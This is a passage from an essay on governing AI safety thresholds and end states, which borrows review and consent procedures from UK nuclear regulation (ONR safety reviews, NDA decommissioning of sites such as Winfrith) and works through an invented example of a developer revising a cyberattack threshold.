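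Tightening a threshold should take effect at once, but loosening one should wait for outside consent, because a threshold that is too lax may allow irreversible harm. Some revisions do both, for example by lowering the limit for one kind of attack and raising it for another. Those should count as loosening, or a company could use a trivial tightening to justify a large loosening. Developers may also hesitate to tighten a threshold if they need permission to loosen it again. The rules could let them tighten it for a fixed period, such as three months, after which the old threshold returns unless somebody makes the change permanent.

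Every criterion needs an expiry date, so that someone has to defend it again even if nothing dramatic has happened. When that date passes, permission to use the model should lapse, but the restrictions should stay in force. Otherwise a developer could escape a limit by waiting for it to expire.

Finally, the developer should name in advance the safe condition it will return to if the safety case fails. That might be the previous model, or the current one with its hacking abilities available only to vetted customers. The developer also has to be able to return to that condition. A company that has published a model's weights can't, and one whose customers have built essential services on the new model may find it too costly.

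### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear operators already follow several of these rules. Under ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), a guide for inspectors, an operator reviews its whole safety case about every ten years and judges whether the plant can run safely for another ten. The operator compares the plant with modern standards, so meeting the standards in force when the plant opened is not enough.

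The operator has to identify the standards it used and the date after which it stopped considering new ones. ONR also advises operators to discuss their choice of standards with it before they start. Both steps make it harder to pick a convenient standard after seeing the results.

Smaller reviews, normally held every one to three years, examine the combined effect of all changes since the last one, to catch modifications that each looked harmless but together reduce safety. If any review finds a problem that seriously compromises safety, the operator should act immediately, which may mean stopping the plant until the problem is fixed or the operator can justify running it. ONR can also order a shutdown.

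An operator that finds a lesser shortfall normally fixes it before ONR decides on the review, a year after the operator submits it, or within two years of that decision. It can leave the shortfall alone if a repair is impracticable or the cost would be grossly disproportionate. It can also argue that the plant will close before the repair does any good, but only if it has guaranteed the closing date, for example in a letter to ONR. Without a guarantee, it has to assume at least ten more years of operation. AI developers could face the same rule. A company that excuses a weak safeguard because it will soon retire the model should have to commit to the retirement date.

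Under ONR's inspection guidance, a successful review leaves the safety case "revalidated until the next periodic review period". This works much like an expiry date, except that an operator that misses its deadline may face enforcement action but doesn't automatically lose its permission. Automatic expiry would suit AI better, because a regulator that had to start proceedings against every late developer would soon fall behind.

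### How Britain changes a nuclear site's end state

Britain also has a procedure for revising end states. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that cleans up the country's old nuclear sites, has to propose an end state for each site, meaning the condition of the land and structures when the work is finished. For many sites, that is decades away.

The NDA (2021) explained in its previous strategy why it doesn't fix end states at the start. Deciding too early could commit people to something unsuitable and exclude options that nobody has thought of yet. But with no end state in mind, it is hard to set objectives for the work, and a contractor might rule out a good option by accident. The NDA therefore adopts a working assumption about each end state, keeps some alternatives in reserve, and drops them as it learns more.

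It also defines "interim states", conditions in which work can safely stop. The current strategy (NDA, 2026) requires people to define these before work begins. Under the 2021 strategy, a facility shouldn't leave a stable interim state until it is clear what will happen to the resulting waste, except in unusual circumstances. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to stay at a level of capability it can monitor until it knows how it will monitor the next one.

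Under *Procedural requirements applicable to NDA's strategy*, a schedule to the Energy Act 2004, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) must review its strategy every five years and send it to ministers for approval, even if it wants to change nothing. It must first consult safety and environmental regulators, local authorities, site operators, their employees and the local bodies set up to discuss each site. It must also consider comments from the public and publish a report on the responses it receives.

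Between reviews, the NDA can make minor changes by itself, but it needs ministers' approval for a revision that would significantly raise costs, significantly alter its priorities among sites, or affect its objectives for a site. Like the order above, the Act treats changes of method differently from changes of objective.

Consultation doesn't always change a strategy much. The NDA's latest strategy drew nearly 100 responses (NEI Magazine, *NDA unveils decommissioning roadmap*), but the NDA (2026) concluded that its overall direction was correct and made only minor updates.

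Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, is an example of a site whose end state changed. The NDA's case study *Optimising Site End States* (2021) traces the original assumptions for its sites to 2006. In September 2017, after a public consultation, Winfrith's operator decided to leave the underground parts of two reactors in place, along with some contaminated ground. Digging everything up would have made the site cleaner, but also put workers at risk and moved the waste to another community. The plan has since changed again. The NDA (2025) reported that the operator would remove one patch of contaminated ground so that regulators could release a larger area sooner.

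The operator can't carry out the new plan without a revised permit. The Environment Agency invited the public to comment in a June 2025 press release, *Winfrith nuclear site*. The agency planned to consult the public again on its likely decision before making a final one in autumn 2026, nine years after the operator changed its assumption.

An operator that decides to leave more waste behind may have learned something, or it may have weakened its objective. The standard for releasing a site helps to tell which. *Management of radioactive waste from decommissioning of nuclear sites* (Environment Agency, Natural Resources Wales and SEPA, 2018) requires the remaining risk to stay within the agencies' guidance levels without anyone having to maintain fences, drains or other controls. Operators can choose how to meet that condition, but they can't replace it with an easier one. If Winfrith meets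 the standard with its reactor basements in place, the operator has learned that it can reach the same level of protection with less digging.

The agencies finished their guidance ten months after Winfrith's operator revised the end state, and they drew on trials of earlier drafts at Winfrith and two other sites. Regulators wrote the standard, which is the main protection against a self-serving one, but it would have been better to finish it before the operator made the revision.

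People still disagree about what Winfrith should become. The plan is to restore it to heathland, but the neighbouring business park wants some of the land for jobs and will probably object, according to *Winfrith decommissioned nuclear site restoration plans* (nuclear-news, 2026, reposted from the Dorset Echo). They can debate this without reopening how much radiation is acceptable, because the release standard has to hold for any later use of the land.

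An end state for AI could be divided in the same way. People could keep a few core requirements fixed, such as their ability to correct or stop the systems they have built, and leave open which jobs AI should do or how quickly it should spread.

### Where the comparison fails

A closed nuclear site gets less dangerous as decommissioning proceeds. According to the NDA, removing the spent fuel and the most radioactive waste takes away over 99% of the radiological hazard, and much of the rest decays. The environment agencies allow an operator to keep a site under control while it waits for that decay, though they are unlikely to accept a wait of more than 300 years. The hazard from an AI model does not decay in this way, and if development continues, each stage is more hazardous than the last. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to leave each stopping point than it needed for the one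 before.

Even a safe stopping point can deteriorate. The Trawsfynydd reactors in Wales shut down in 1991 and have since deteriorated so much that preparing them for another long wait would take substantial work, so the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority chose to dismantle them sooner. A model that was safe to leave on sale last year may also need attention, because attackers have had a year to study its safeguards.

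Operating reactors are a closer match to AI systems than closed sites are, since they stay hazardous, but their hazard changes slowly enough for a ten-year review. If the risk from AI doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration, it would grow about a billionfold in ten years. Even with the shorter nuclear review intervals of one to three years, it would grow between eightfold and 512-fold from one review to the next. Changes in capability would therefore have to trigger AI reviews, with a fixed date only as a backstop.

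Ministers can also give the NDA orders about its objectives for a site, and it has no competitors. An AI developer that keeps to an agreed end state can't make its rivals do the same. The nuclear procedures are therefore a better guide to who should approve a change than to how fast the process should run, and they don't help when no common authority governs the developers.

### Three revisions of one threshold

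An invented example shows how the five rules work together. A developer has to keep the yearly chance of a ruinous cyberattack carried out with its model at or below 1 in 10,000. In January, it expects 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack, and its ordinary safeguards let 1 in 20 through. With help from a model that scores 50 on a hacking test, a group that gets through succeeds 1 time in 10,000. The yearly risk is then

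20 × 1/20 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10,000.

The developer sets its threshold at 50, and any model that scores higher needs stricter safeguards. We assume that the attackers' chance of success doubles with every ten points and that each threshold lasts six months.

In March, the developer's best model scores 40. A trial on realistic copies of company networks shows that the test was misleading, and that attackers using a model that scores 50 would succeed only 1 time in 40,000. That rate doubles twice between scores of 50 and 70, which brings it back to 1 in 10,000, so the developer proposes a threshold of 70. Outside reviewers repeat the trial and agree. The new threshold allows more capable models without allowing more risk, and no model's approval depended on the change when it was made.

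In May, the developer releases a model that scores 65. The developer promises to restrict access to the model's hacking abilities to vetted security staff if the safety case fails.

By July, the number of groups attempting attacks has doubled to 40. The risk at a score of 70 is now

40 × 1/20 × 1/10,000 = 2 in 10,000,

so the developer lowers the threshold to 60 that day. The model it released in May is suddenly over the limit. The developer returns to the safe condition it named and restricts the hacking abilities until the stricter safeguards are ready. Some customers are annoyed, but they knew that this could happen.

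In November, a new model scores 72. The stricter safeguards are still three months away, and a rival has just released a similar model. The developer raises the threshold from 70 to 75 and gives two reasons: companies now repair software flaws faster, which halves attackers' chance of success, and test scores vary by a few points, so a model slightly over 70 shouldn't count as over.

If the claim about repairs is true, it justifies a threshold of 70, because halving the chance of success offsets one doubling. The claim about variation is a reason to set the threshold lower, because a model that scores 68 might have a true score of 72. At 75, the yearly risk is 1.4 in 10,000 even with the faster repairs, and 2.8 in 10,000 if the repairs make no difference.

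| Revision | Before the result? | Within the risk limit? | Outside consent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 50 to 70 | Yes | Yes | Needed and given | Allowed |
| July, 70 to 60 | No, a model scoring 65 was on sale | Yes | Not needed, because it tightens | Takes effect at once |
| November, 60 to 75 | No, the new model had scored 72 | No | Needed, but nobody asked | Rejected |

Outsiders are most likely to misjudge revisions like the November one, because part of it may be right. Reviewers could check the evidence about repairs and approve a threshold of 70 for later models. Meanwhile, the developer could finish its safeguards or release the new model without its hacking abilities. If the developer believes 1.4 in 10,000 is an acceptable risk, it can ask the legislature to change the limit, but it shouldn't present that request as a correction to a test.

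### Do strict rules lock in early mistakes?

People set many of these limits before they know much about the models, so some early limits will be wrong. Anthropic, for example, decided within about a year that its safeguards for one ability were too strict. If outside reviewers have to approve every loosening, they may keep a useful model from patients, or from people who defend computer networks, because of an error the developer has already found.

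These rules slow down only one kind of correction, though. A developer can tighten a limit that is too lax on the day it discovers the mistake, but it has to convince somebody else before relaxing one that is too strict. Winfrith's original end state changed after 11 years, so a formal procedure doesn't have to make an objective permanent.

The delay still has a price, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth paying. Suppose a threshold that a developer has wrongly loosened adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If one request in five is unsound, and each error would otherwise last a year, a review that catches them all saves an average of

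1/5 × $500 million = $100 million per request.

If waiting costs the public $50 million a month, a review is worthwhile only if it takes less than two months. A nine-year process like Winfrith's would be far too long for most AI thresholds. Reviewers should therefore have a deadline and enough staff to meet it. If they miss it, the request should go to a higher authority rather than be approved automatically, which would reward developers for overwhelming reviewers with paperwork. A longer review is easier to justify when the risk is a disaster that society couldn't recover from, because a dollar figure means little in that case.

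The objection is more serious when it concerns the end state, because an early mistake there could misdirect everything else. That is a good reason to keep as few parts of the end state fixed as possible, and to choose ones that help people correct their other mistakes. People who can still stop and change their AI systems can later decide that they were too cautious about superintelligence, but if they give up that ability and regret it, they may have no way to revise the decision.
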